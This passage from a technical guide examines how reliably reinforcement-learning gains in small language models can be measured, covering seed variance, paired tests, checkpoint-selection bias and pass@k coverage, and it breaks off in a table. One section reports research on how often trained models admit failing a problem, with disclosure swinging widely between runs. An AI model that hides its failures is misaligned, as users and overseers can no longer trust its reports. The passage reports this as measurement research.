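| 64 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

Going from 10 responses to 64 barely reduces the total error. Even with 64, the 95 percent interval extends roughly 12 points either side of the score. The error from the choice of problems is irrelevant to a claim about AIME 2024 alone, but applies in full to a claim about competition mathematics.

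Adding questions reduces both terms. For a model that is right about half the time, the 95 percent margin of error is 16.3 points with 36 questions, 4.4 with 500 and 3.1 with 1,000, according to *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few GPUs.

### The same test, repeated

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), is the source of the standardised baseline scores used earlier. They also tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used for sampling, and scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC. They describe variation of this size as a standard deviation, but the standard deviations in their main results never exceed 9 points, so it is probably the full range. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on small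 tests like these.

Test settings had effects of similar size. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing *top-p*, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, moved them by up to 8. Higher temperatures raised peak scores but made results less stable. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore suggest tuning these settings separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across tests.

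The same model's AIME 2024 score also varied across five computing clusters, by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Sampling error explains part of this variation, since five averages that each have a standard error of 2 points would typically span 4 or 5 points. Switching between two evaluation programs made no difference to one model but changed another's score from 22.2 to 17.7 percent.

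Setting the temperature to zero doesn't eliminate variation between runs. In *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025), which repeats each test configuration 30 times, scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7. On one question-answering test, the best prompting strategy beat the next best in only 77 percent of paired runs. Those experiments used commercial models over the internet, where the user controls neither hardware nor software, so a researcher testing a small model on one machine may see less variation.

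Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models under a single set-up, with ten runs on AIME and AMC and three on MATH-500. The table shows the average scores and, for AIME, the standard deviation across runs. The first row of each group shows the starting model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B** | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 71.5 | 84.9 |
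| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 73.0 | 84.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 78.8 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 56.2 | 64.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 ± 5.2 | 10.7 ± 3.4 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 66.2 | 79.4 |

Open-RS2 comes from a project that trained a small reasoning model for $42 and reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and a third test. In the standard set-up, Open-RS2 led its starting model by 2.6 points on AIME 2024, with a standard error of 2.9 points from sampling alone. The project's other two models did no better. Most other models trained from the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model also showed no significant gain.

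DeepScaleR, a model released with a problem set of the same name, is the clear exception. It gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024, about three standard errors, and 8.0 points on AIME 2025.

The gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B held up better. The trained models gained 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, far more than sampling error on 500 problems could explain. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but nothing on AIME 2025, a difference that Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They also note that these gains are smaller than those from Qwen's own instruction tuning. That is true on MATH-500, where the instruction-tuned model scored 82.9 percent, but not on AIME 2024, where it scored 15.7 percent.

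All of these repeats are new tests of models that were trained only once. They show that the released Open-RS2 model is hardly better than its starting point, but not whether the same recipe would usually produce such a model, or whether DeepScaleR's recipe would work as well a second time.

### Two models on the same problems

When two models answer the same problems, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so the choice of problems affects the difference between the scores less than it affects either score. A *paired test* makes use of this by using the difference between the models' results on each problem.

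In one of Verma's examples, a trained model scored 90.5 percent on 200 problems and the untrained model 89.5, or 181 correct answers against 179. If the two models had answered separate sets of problems, the difference would have a standard error of about 3.0 points. A paired test counts only the problems that exactly one model solved. If there were six of these, four solved by the trained model and two by the untrained one, the standard error would be √6/200, or 1.2 points. If there were 30, split 16 to 14, it would be 2.7 points. In both cases, a gain of one point could easily be chance.

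The method also works with repeated samples. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) propose Cue-GRPO, a variant of GRPO that gives more credit to correct solutions whose approach is rare within the group. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each algorithm and had both resulting models answer 90 AIME problems 256 times each. The Cue-GRPO model gave more correct answers on 29 problems, the ordinary GRPO model on 15, and they tied on 46.

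If the methods were equally good, each of the 44 untied problems would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 29 to 15 would occur 4.9 percent of the time. Cue-GRPO averaged 2.52 more correct answers per problem out of 256 attempts (95 percent interval, 1.14 to 4.09), a gain of 1.0 percentage point in pass@1.

### Three training seeds

Cao and colleagues then trained both methods with two more seeds. The results show that a paired test on one pair of models can establish little about a method.

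| Training seed | GRPO, pass@1 | Cue-GRPO, pass@1 | Difference | GRPO, pass@256 | Cue-GRPO, pass@256 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (main) | 7.6 | 8.6 | +1.0 | 47.8 | 52.2 | +4.4 |
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | −0.1 | 43.3 | 46.7 | +3.4 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | −0.5 | 44.4 | 46.7 | +2.3 |

The gain in pass@1 appears only with the main seed. One of the ordinary GRPO runs scored 8.7 percent, higher than the main Cue-GRPO run. The two main models probably do differ on problems like these, as the paired test indicated. But the test treats both models as fixed, so its interval does not account for how much a new training run would change them.

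The gain in pass@256 is more consistent. It appears with all three Qwen seeds and in a single pair of runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where Cue-GRPO led by 3.4 points. The evidence is still thin, because the three Qwen gains are four, three and two extra problems out of 90. With the main seed, Cue-GRPO solved eight problems that GRPO never solved, and GRPO solved four that Cue-GRPO never solved. Twelve fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 39 percent of the time. If the six Qwen runs are treated as independent, the average gain of 3.3 points is about 1.5 standard errors.

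Even repeating a run with the same seed may not reproduce its result. For a separate set of experiments, Cao and colleagues trained ordinary GRPO again with seed 42 and the same settings. The second run's pass@128 was 37.8 percent, against 41.7 percent for the first. This 3.9-point gap is larger than Cue-GRPO's 3.0-point lead over GRPO on that measure in the main experiment. Some of the gap may come from the test, which used 256 answers per problem for the first run but 128 for the second.

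Runs with the same seed can still give different results, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested this by changing only how the software split each batch of training data into smaller pieces, which would make no difference to the update in exact arithmetic. Across six ways of splitting the batch, with the same seed, a small Qwen model solved between 32.7 and 46.3 percent of its problems. When they repeated a run with exactly the same configuration, they got an identical result five times out of five.

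### How many training runs

A standard formula gives the number of training runs needed. Suppose that runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that each of two methods gets $n$ runs. The difference between their averages then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80 percent chance of this happening, the true difference $\Delta$ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting $\Delta$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

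$$n = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

with $z_\alpha = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$. Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between training runs. To detect a true difference of 5 points, each method then needs $2 \times 7.85 \times 25/25 = 15.7$ runs, which rounds up to 16. A difference of 3 points needs 44 runs and one of 2 points needs 99, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

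The same formula gives the smallest difference that a given number of runs can reliably detect. Researchers commonly use three runs per method, and *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also relies on three-seed comparisons. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 points for three runs per method. For one run per method it is about 20 points, and only if the researcher already knows the standard deviation from other runs. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores varied this much, confirming the 7.7-point advantage of true rewards over random ones would take seven runs with each type of reward.

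The formula should include only the variation between separate training runs, because score changes between checkpoints of one run, or between repeated tests of one model, can be much larger or smaller. Verma applied the formula to earlier conclusions and withdrew one, that a 4-bit compressed format matched full precision in quality, because it rested on a single seed.

Other studies have found similar variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tunes a 35-billion-parameter model, estimates that it would need about 11 seeds to confirm an effect of 6.3 points and about 40 for one of 3.2. Both estimates imply a standard deviation of about 5 points under the same assumptions. Feng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 20 times, and the resulting models solved between 34.0 and 49.0 percent of the problems, which suggests a standard deviation of about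 4 points. In a different set-up with a 32-billion-parameter model, eight runs ranged from 30.2 to 61.9 percent.

Some studies have found much less variation. The three GRPO runs of Cao and colleagues had pass@1 scores between 7.6 and 8.7 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. With so little variation, six runs per method would be enough to detect a one-point gain. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three runs of a training stage called FGPO produced models that answered 69.2, 67.7 and 67.2 percent of trivia questions correctly, a standard deviation of about 1 point. All three runs started from the same partly trained model, so this standard deviation excludes any variation from the earlier stages.

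These small figures are weak evidence that scores vary little between runs, because three runs give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent interval runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it, so the true standard deviation for the FGPO stage could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6.5 points. The differences between studies also have real causes. Cao and colleagues' models solved few problems on a single attempt, which leaves little room for variation in points, and averaging 256 answers to each problem removed nearly all the sampling error. Researchers can't safely use a standard deviation from another study and need to measure it with their own model, recipe and test.

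Reducing the variation can take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, training in the compressed 4-bit format had about a third of the standard deviation of ordinary training. The number of runs needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it fell from 56 to about seven.

### Random-reward runs

Random-reward arms can need far more runs than the main arm. In the case described earlier, Mao and colleagues trained one OLMo-2 checkpoint eight times, and four of the runs produced at least 93 percent of the total improvement. The average gain was 26.8 points, but the standard deviation was roughly 30, so a 95 percent interval for the average is about 2 to 52 points.

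If half of all random-reward runs fail to improve, a researcher who trains three of them has a one-in-eight chance of seeing no gain in any and giving the main reward all the credit. Plotting every run shows the split between those that improve and those that don't, which an average hides.

When the two arms vary by different amounts, the sum of their variances replaces $2\sigma^2$ in the formula. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points in the main arm and 30 in the random arm, and the researcher wants to detect a difference of 20 points. With equal numbers, each arm needs 19 runs, or 38 in total. Giving 20 runs to the random arm and 5 to the main arm can detect the same difference with 25. The formula assumes that averages are roughly normal, so it is only a guide when the runs' scores form two separate clusters.

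True rewards can also produce varied results. Four runs that started from the checkpoint at the end of OLMo-2's main pretraining stage and used true rewards finished between 61.5 and 90.5 percent. All four began at 2.5 percent, so even the worst gained 59 points. Four runs are enough to establish a gain that large, but not to rank two rewards that both produce it.

### The best checkpoint

During training, researchers save a checkpoint every so often and test it. If they report the highest score, they pick out good luck along with good training. The bias is worse when they choose the best checkpoint separately for each test. Take a model whose true accuracy stays constant at 33 percent on one test and 43 percent on another, with the following measured scores:

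| Checkpoint | Test A | Test B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 30 | 46 | 38 |
| Step 200 | 36 | 40 | 38 |
| Step 300 | 33 | 43 | 38 |
| Best on each test | 36 | 46 | 41 |

A paper that reported the last row would show an average of 41 percent, although no checkpoint averaged more than 38 percent. The extra 3 percentage points come entirely from the selection.

The bias from reporting the best checkpoint's score grows with the number of checkpoints. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. Suppose a model's true score on a 30-problem test stays at 30 percent throughout training. With one response per problem and a sampling error of 6.4 points, the best of ten checkpoints will score about 40 percent on average. With ten responses per problem, the bias falls from about 10 points to 3.

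An untrained model is usually tested only once, so when it is compared with a trained model's best checkpoint, the whole selection bias counts as a gain from training. When two training arms each report the best of ten checkpoints, much of the bias cancels, unless one arm's scores vary more, as the random arm's often do. The study of training on one problem also reported peak scores, so its gains are probably a little too high, but selection alone could not produce gains of more than 30 points on a 500-problem test.

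Verma describes a case where selection mattered more. A search agent's checkpoint from step 750 scored 66.7 percent on one set of trivia questions and 41.7 percent on another, with about 36 questions in each. On 500 questions from each set, it scored 55.6 and 35.0 percent. Drops of this size are within the error of a 36-question test, but a checkpoint chosen for its high score is more likely to fall than rise on a retest.

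The safest remedy is to choose the final step before training starts. Researchers can also choose the checkpoint on one set of problems and report its score on another. A third option is to average several checkpoints. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), a study of programming models, reports the average of the last four checkpoints in each run. The study also selected a group of five models on one set of programming problems and tested it on a newer set. A group chosen directly on the newer problems scored higher, as expected when the same problems are used for choosing and for scoring.

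Choosing the measure after seeing the results causes a similar bias. Verma compared four ways of stabilising training. One had the highest validation accuracy at step 40, and another had the highest training reward over the first 100 steps. Someone who chose the measure afterwards could have declared either method the winner.

### Behaviour that the reward ignores

All of these calculations use the variation in one score, and other aspects of a model's behaviour may vary far more. Feng and colleagues studied *failure disclosure*, which is how often a model admits it when it fails to solve a problem. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Supervised training had first taught the model to report its failures, but the reward in reinforcement learning depended only on whether it solved the problem.

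Across the 20 training runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the disclosure rate (the share of failures that the model admitted) ranged from 25.7 to 90.3 percent, with a standard deviation 3.9 times that of the share of problems solved. Across 20 runs of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the disclosure rate ranged from 7.2 to 90.3 percent and varied 7.5 times as much as the share of problems solved. If the standard deviation is about 16 points, as the Qwen figures suggest, detecting a 10-point change in disclosure would take about 40 runs per method. A researcher who compared one run of each method could easily mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of the new reward on the model's honesty.

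The differences can arise late in training. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues restored the same half-trained model ten times and changed only the random numbers used to sample responses from then on. By the end of training, disclosure ranged from 11.2 to 88.0 percent. This was the most extreme of eight such tests, and the standard deviation in a typical one was about 10 percentage points.

Feng and colleagues think that behaviour varies in this way when training doesn't specify when it should occur. They tested this with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When the supervised examples contained the phrase but nothing in the prompt determined when to use it, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0 to 90 percent across runs. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use it, the model still followed the rule perfectly at the end of 19 of 20 runs.

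Adding a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point on failed but properly formatted responses made disclosure much more consistent between runs on both tasks tested. However, the 1.5-billion-parameter models also solved fewer problems.

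## Checking whether training reaches problems the base model could not solve

A new reward can beat random rewards on fresh problems over enough seeds just by making the model more often write a solution it already wrote one time in twenty. To find out whether the trained model can solve problems the base model couldn't, a researcher has to give the base model many attempts at each one.

### Many attempts at one problem

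If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is right is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If an untrained model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, the chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.038, so its pass@64 is about 96 percent. Training that raises pass@1 to 80 percent adds 75 points to pass@1 but can add only about 4 to pass@64, because it mostly makes the model more reliable on a problem it could already solve. If the untrained model had instead succeeded only once in 100,000 attempts, its pass@64 would have been about 0.06 percent, and training it to the same 80 percent would have raised pass@1 by about 80 points and pass@64 by almost 100.

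In practice nobody knows $p$. Researchers draw $n$ responses to each problem and count the correct ones, $c$. Putting $c/n$ into the formula gives too low a figure on average, so they use an unbiased estimator instead, the share of all possible sets of $k$ responses that contain a correct one:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If one of four responses is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it. The estimate of pass@2 is therefore 50 percent, whereas the simple formula gives 44 percent. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all its problems.

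That average can hide cases where training improves the model on one problem and makes it worse on another. Suppose the untrained model solves each of two problems 5 percent of the time, and training raises the first to 80 percent and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5 to 40 percent, while average pass@64 falls from 96 to 50 percent. The trained model has the higher average pass@k until k reaches 14.

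### The crossing curves

Curves that cross in this way started the dispute over whether RLVR teaches models anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with versions trained by RLVR, drawing up to 1,024 responses per problem. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models overtook them at large $k$. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$.

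They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

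The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement with almost no loss of coverage. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by 3 points but lowered pass@256 by 4. MATH-500 provides little evidence either way because the untrained model already solves 96 percent of its problems in 256 attempts.

On AIME 2024, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its SimpleRL-Zoo version solved 19, all of which the untrained model had also solved. The same measure can show when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from a stronger model's solutions, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

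Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what its RLVR-trained version can do. Later studies found larger gains and losses in the problems models could solve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 study of coverage, training on mathematics raised the number of AIME 2025 problems solved by a Qwen model from 23 to 25 out of 30 and lowered the number solved by a Gemma model from 20 to 18. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports averages over five tests for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with 256 responses per problem. After GRPO, the model solved 5.4 percent of the problems for the first time and no longer solved 6.3 percent.

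Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will miss it in 37 percent of 256-attempt tests, so even an unchanged model would seem to gain and lose problems on a retest. Sampling the base model twice shows how many gains and losses to expect from chance alone.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) interprets a crossing as a sign that training has moved success from some problems to others, rather than as a ceiling on the base model. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a related result under the assumption that training only changes how often the language model picks each strategy from a fixed set. When the strategies specialise in different problems, any update that raises pass@1 must lower success on some problem. The theorem explains why coverage can shrink, but it can't settle whether training creates new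 strategies, because it assumes a fixed set.

In *Reachability Is Not Realization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared base and trained models question by question. They call a question reachable if the model answers it correctly at least once in a fixed number of attempts. Mao and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include what further training could achieve. In four comparisons of 300 questions each, the trained models correctly answered between 11 and 68 questions that the base model had got wrong in its ordinary single answer. The base model had answered every one of these correctly at least once within 200 attempts.

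The loss of coverage varied greatly between recipes. SimpleRL-Zoo's training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-answer score on DART-Math from 68.3 to 80.3 percent, while the share of questions it could solve in 200 attempts fell only from 94.0 to 93.3 percent. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, the single-answer score rose from 55.0 to 69.7 percent, but the share it could solve in 200 attempts fell from 96.0 to 82.7 percent, a loss of 40 questions.

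### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also miss a problem because it runs out of tokens. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) separates gains from fixing this from other gains. The study covers 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each trained by reinforcement learning from a *thinking* model, one that already writes long reasoning before it answers. The main tests were 300 physics problems and MATH-500, and each model answered every problem eight times.

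Yang splits the change in pass@1 into *finishing* (answering before the token limit), *reliability* (being right once finished) and *reach* (solving problems the other model can't). Leaving reach aside, suppose a base model finishes 50 percent of its responses and gets 60 percent of those right, so its pass@1 is 30 percent. After training, it finishes 80 percent and gets 65 percent of those right, so its pass@1 is 52 percent. Finishing accounts for (0.80 − 0.50) × 0.65 = 19.5 points of the gain, and reliability accounts for 0.50 × (0.65 − 0.60) = 2.5 points.

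With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing the response within the limit accounted for 82 percent of the change in scores. Much of the trained models' advantage disappears when the base models get a higher token limit. On problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68 percent and the base models scored 44 percent. With 64,000 tokens, the base models reached 80 percent on those problems.

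The comparison is fairer when each model is given the token limit used in its own training. On physics, the four recipes whose base models often hit that limit gained 7.8 points from finishing more answers within it and 0.2 from reliability. The other sixteen gained 0.2 points from finishing more answers and 3.2 from reliability. Solving problems that the base model could not solve added an average of 0.3 points across all twenty recipes, and never more than 2.1 on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

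A problem counts towards reach only if the other model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. This can still happen by chance, since a model that solves a problem 20 percent of the time will fail all eight attempts 17 percent of the time. Yang therefore swaps the two models, computes the same quantity, and subtracts it.

With a 16,000-token limit, the 18 smaller pairs of models gave 5,400 combinations of pair and problem. Only the trained model solved the problem in 392 of them, and only the base model in 457. A paper that reported only the 392 would seem to have found a great deal of new ability. In two thirds of the 849 cases that only one model solved, the other model had left at least one attempt unfinished. Excluding those cases leaves 128 for the trained models and 153 for the base models. Several recipes train with longer limits, which puts their models at some disadvantage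 here.

Yang examined 144 problems that only the trained model had solved. Of the 121 found at 16,000 tokens, the base model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. In other cases, the answers differed only in form. In five of the 144 cases, the base model got the physics wrong in every sample.

Yang also tested whether the trained models reason in new ways even on problems that both models can solve. Yang took 143 pairs of solutions in which the trained model was right and the base model wrong, and had a language model look for steps that appeared in only one solution of each pair, without telling it which model wrote which. It reported such a step in 80 of the trained models' solutions and 71 of the base models'. Yang then checked a random sample of 50 pairs and confirmed 10 of the 26 steps reported for the trained models and 9 of the 19 for the base models. Nine of the ten confirmed steps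 from trained models also appeared in other responses by the base model.

This is good evidence that the recipes mostly made existing reasoning more reliable. It is weaker evidence about reach, because the definition leaves out problems on which the base model was never right but sometimes ran out of tokens. Counting those as unsolved would raise the reach of ProRL v2, a model trained for 3,000 steps, to 6.7 points. Physics also made up about 1 percent or less of the training data in nearly every recipe that states its mix, so the models were unlikely to learn to solve new physics problems. However, results were similar on competition mathematics, which every recipe included in training.

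### Success rates before training

A more direct test is to measure each skill before training and then record which ones the model learns. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, using problems from atmospheric science in which a familiar formula stops being valid. For example, a linear formula gives a good estimate of the warming effect of a small rise in carbon dioxide, but for a doubling it gives 5.35 watts per square metre, while the correct logarithmic formula gives 3.71.

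The study also includes a random-reward control, which most claims about reasoning lack. Training Qwen3-8B with true rewards on 190 problems raised its accuracy by 19 to 24 points on several held-out sets, some from other sciences. Random rewards changed accuracy by −3.9 to +3.0 points, so the correctness information in the reward clearly caused the gain.

In a second experiment, Qwen3-8B was more likely to learn a physical mechanism from such rewards if more of its attempts had succeeded before training. Ran and colleagues drew 64 responses to each of 20 problems for each of 70 mechanisms, then trained on the same mechanisms and tested with new numbers. For 14 mechanisms, the model had found no correct answer in 1,280 attempts, and it failed to learn 13 of these with every reward and seed unless it first imitated worked solutions. It learned 6 of the 32 mechanisms where fewer than 0.5 percent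 of attempts had succeeded, and all 10 where more than 10 percent had.

Much of this happens because GRPO needs both right and wrong answers in a group to make an update. If each response is correct with probability $p$, a group of eight contains both with probability $1 - (1-p)^8 - p^8$. That is 4 percent when $p$ is 0.5 percent, and 57 percent when $p$ is 10 percent. Another 200 training steps on eight mechanisms the model had not learned taught it none of them. For seven of the eight, none of about 8,500 attempts earned a reward.

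The rule was weaker for Qwen3.5-9B, which learned two of the five mechanisms it had never solved. With no successes in 1,280 attempts, the average success rate is probably below about 0.25 percent, but it may not be zero.

For 17 mechanisms that reinforcement learning alone had failed to teach, the researchers randomly assigned zero, one, two or four worked examples for the model to imitate before reinforcement learning. The model had written these examples itself when given the right formula. It learned the mechanism in 16 of 26 cases with examples and in none of 8 without them. One example brought accuracy to only 3.3 percent, but those rare successes were enough for reinforcement learning to raise it to 55.0 percent. A smaller replication on another model showed a similar pattern but missed the criterion that the researchers had set in advance.

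In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measure how the chance of learning a rare behavior depends on the expected number of groups of attempts that include a success. They trained very small models from scratch on a puzzle in which a key usually opens a chest, but after a few failures the player should switch to another tool. Since they wrote all the training data, they could set how rare the switch was. If a single attempt switches and wins with probability $p$, the chance that at least one attempt in a group of $N$ does so is $1-(1-p)^N$. Adding these chances over the whole run gives the expected number of successful groups. The chance of learning the switch was 10% with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80.

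Here, "could not learn" means "did not learn within the training budget." None of 90 runs learned the switch when it appeared in at most one of every 232 relevant decisions in the pretraining data. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the one-in-232 switch.

This threshold has not been tested on ordinary language models. If it applied to them, a skill that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would need about 4,400 groups of eight attempts for even odds. A 300-step run with 64 questions per step provides 19,200 groups, but a skill that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would need about 440,000.

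Chen, He and Zhao (2026) report in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* that models fail to learn many hard examples even though they sample correct responses to them during training.

### Cases of new ability

The strongest evidence against the view that RLVR only sharpens comes from a task on which the starting model always failed. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct puzzles based on an old computer game, each requiring a program to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented the programming language, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. Before training, pass@128 was zero on the 100 test puzzles, but the trained model solved all of them.

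Ordinary GRPO failed here because no response ever earned a reward. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. After about 100 steps, the model produced some complete solutions, though still less than 1 percent of the time. The researchers then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for another 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent.

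By the pass@k measure this is new ability, which rules out the claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model past its starting point. The result also agrees with the physics study. In both cases the model needed help to produce its first successes, which came from worked examples in the physics study and partial credit here. This is the kind of result to look for when a paper credits its reward design, because it includes a control in which the model was trained with an all-or-nothing reward and failed to learn.

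The evidence from longer training is less clear. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a prolonged training project, as having expanded the range of two-dimensional letter puzzles a model could solve, where the original model did badly. Yang found little such expansion in physics and mathematics. ProRL v2 reliably solved only three problems that its base model had got wrong eight times, though it accounted for two of the five confirmed physics wins. The two findings are compatible, since the puzzles are narrow and unfamiliar, and the base model had been trained far more on mathematics.

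The starting model also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint, but raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32 when applied after supervised fine-tuning. However, Yue and colleagues also trained base models directly, and some of their pass@k curves for the base and trained models crossed only after hundreds of attempts, so a gain at pass@32 could still disappear at pass@256.

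Agents that use tools are another exception. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a category of tasks on which the trained agent scored slightly lower than the base model with one attempt (33.5 percent against 36.3) but 4 points higher with 64 attempts. If training had only made existing solutions more frequent, the trained agent's lead should have been largest with one attempt.

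For a small model trained on ordinary mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the better default assumption is sharpening, meaning that training made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. A claim of new ability is more believable when the base model almost never succeeds even with many attempts, its earlier training could not have included the task, and the paper explains how the first successes arose.

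### Lucky guesses, prompts and decoding

This check treats a correct answer as a sign that the model can solve the problem, which gets riskier as $k$ grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts on 64 percent of the problems. Real models don't guess uniformly, but a base model usually spreads its answers more widely than a trained one, so lucky guesses probably raise its score more at large $k$.

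Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, they found at least one sound solution by the base model for 24 of 25 problems, and by the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found one for 5 of 6 problems with the base model and 4 of 6 with the trained model.

However, it is hard to judge whether a response's reasoning is sound. In one base-model response that they print as correct, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model still reaches the right answer, 73.

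If a response contains a method that can be rerun, changing the numbers in the problem is an easier test. Qwen3-8B wrote its physics solutions as programs, and Ran and colleagues reran the rare correct ones with new values. Only about half still gave the right answer. When they counted only those as correct, the model's success before training predicted even better which mechanisms it would learn. For ordinary programming tasks, a good set of test cases serves the same purpose.

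The prompt also affects what a model appears able to solve. Li and colleagues tested a trained model on GSM8K questions that the base model could solve but did not answer correctly by default. The trained model answered 46.4 percent correctly with its own prompt format and 19.2 percent with the base model's format.

The way the software picks tokens also affects pass@256. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests a trained Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems and reports a pass@256 of 58.3 percent at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4 at 0.6 and 59.1 at 0.8. A difference of 3 points is as large as many of the gaps in this dispute. Combining the trained model with the base model had a bigger effect, raising pass@256 to 67.5 percent. The software sampled from the base model wherever the two models agreed and took the trained model's preferred token wherever they disagreed. Some of the coverage that seems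 lost after training may therefore be recoverable without further training.

Temperature doesn't fully explain why the pass@k curves cross. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large $k$.

With few responses per problem, even the ranking of models by pass@k can be unstable. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues) proposes instead estimating each model's underlying success rate, with an interval around it. Checking whether training reaches new problems requires a separate estimate for each problem, because the average success rate is the same for a model that solves every problem 5 percent of the time and one that solves 5 percent of the problems every time.

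## Designing and reporting a study whose gain can be believed

Few groups can run every check, so they need to run them in a sensible order. Training eight random-reward models to explain a 20-point gain would be a waste if scoring with a second answer extractor would have reduced the gain to three points.

Before training, the researchers need to write down the step at which training will end, which score will be the main one, and the smallest difference they will count as a gain. This takes no extra resources. The other checks are ordered roughly from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most.

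| Check | Added cost | Rival explanation it tests | What a small budget should buy |
|---|---|---|---|
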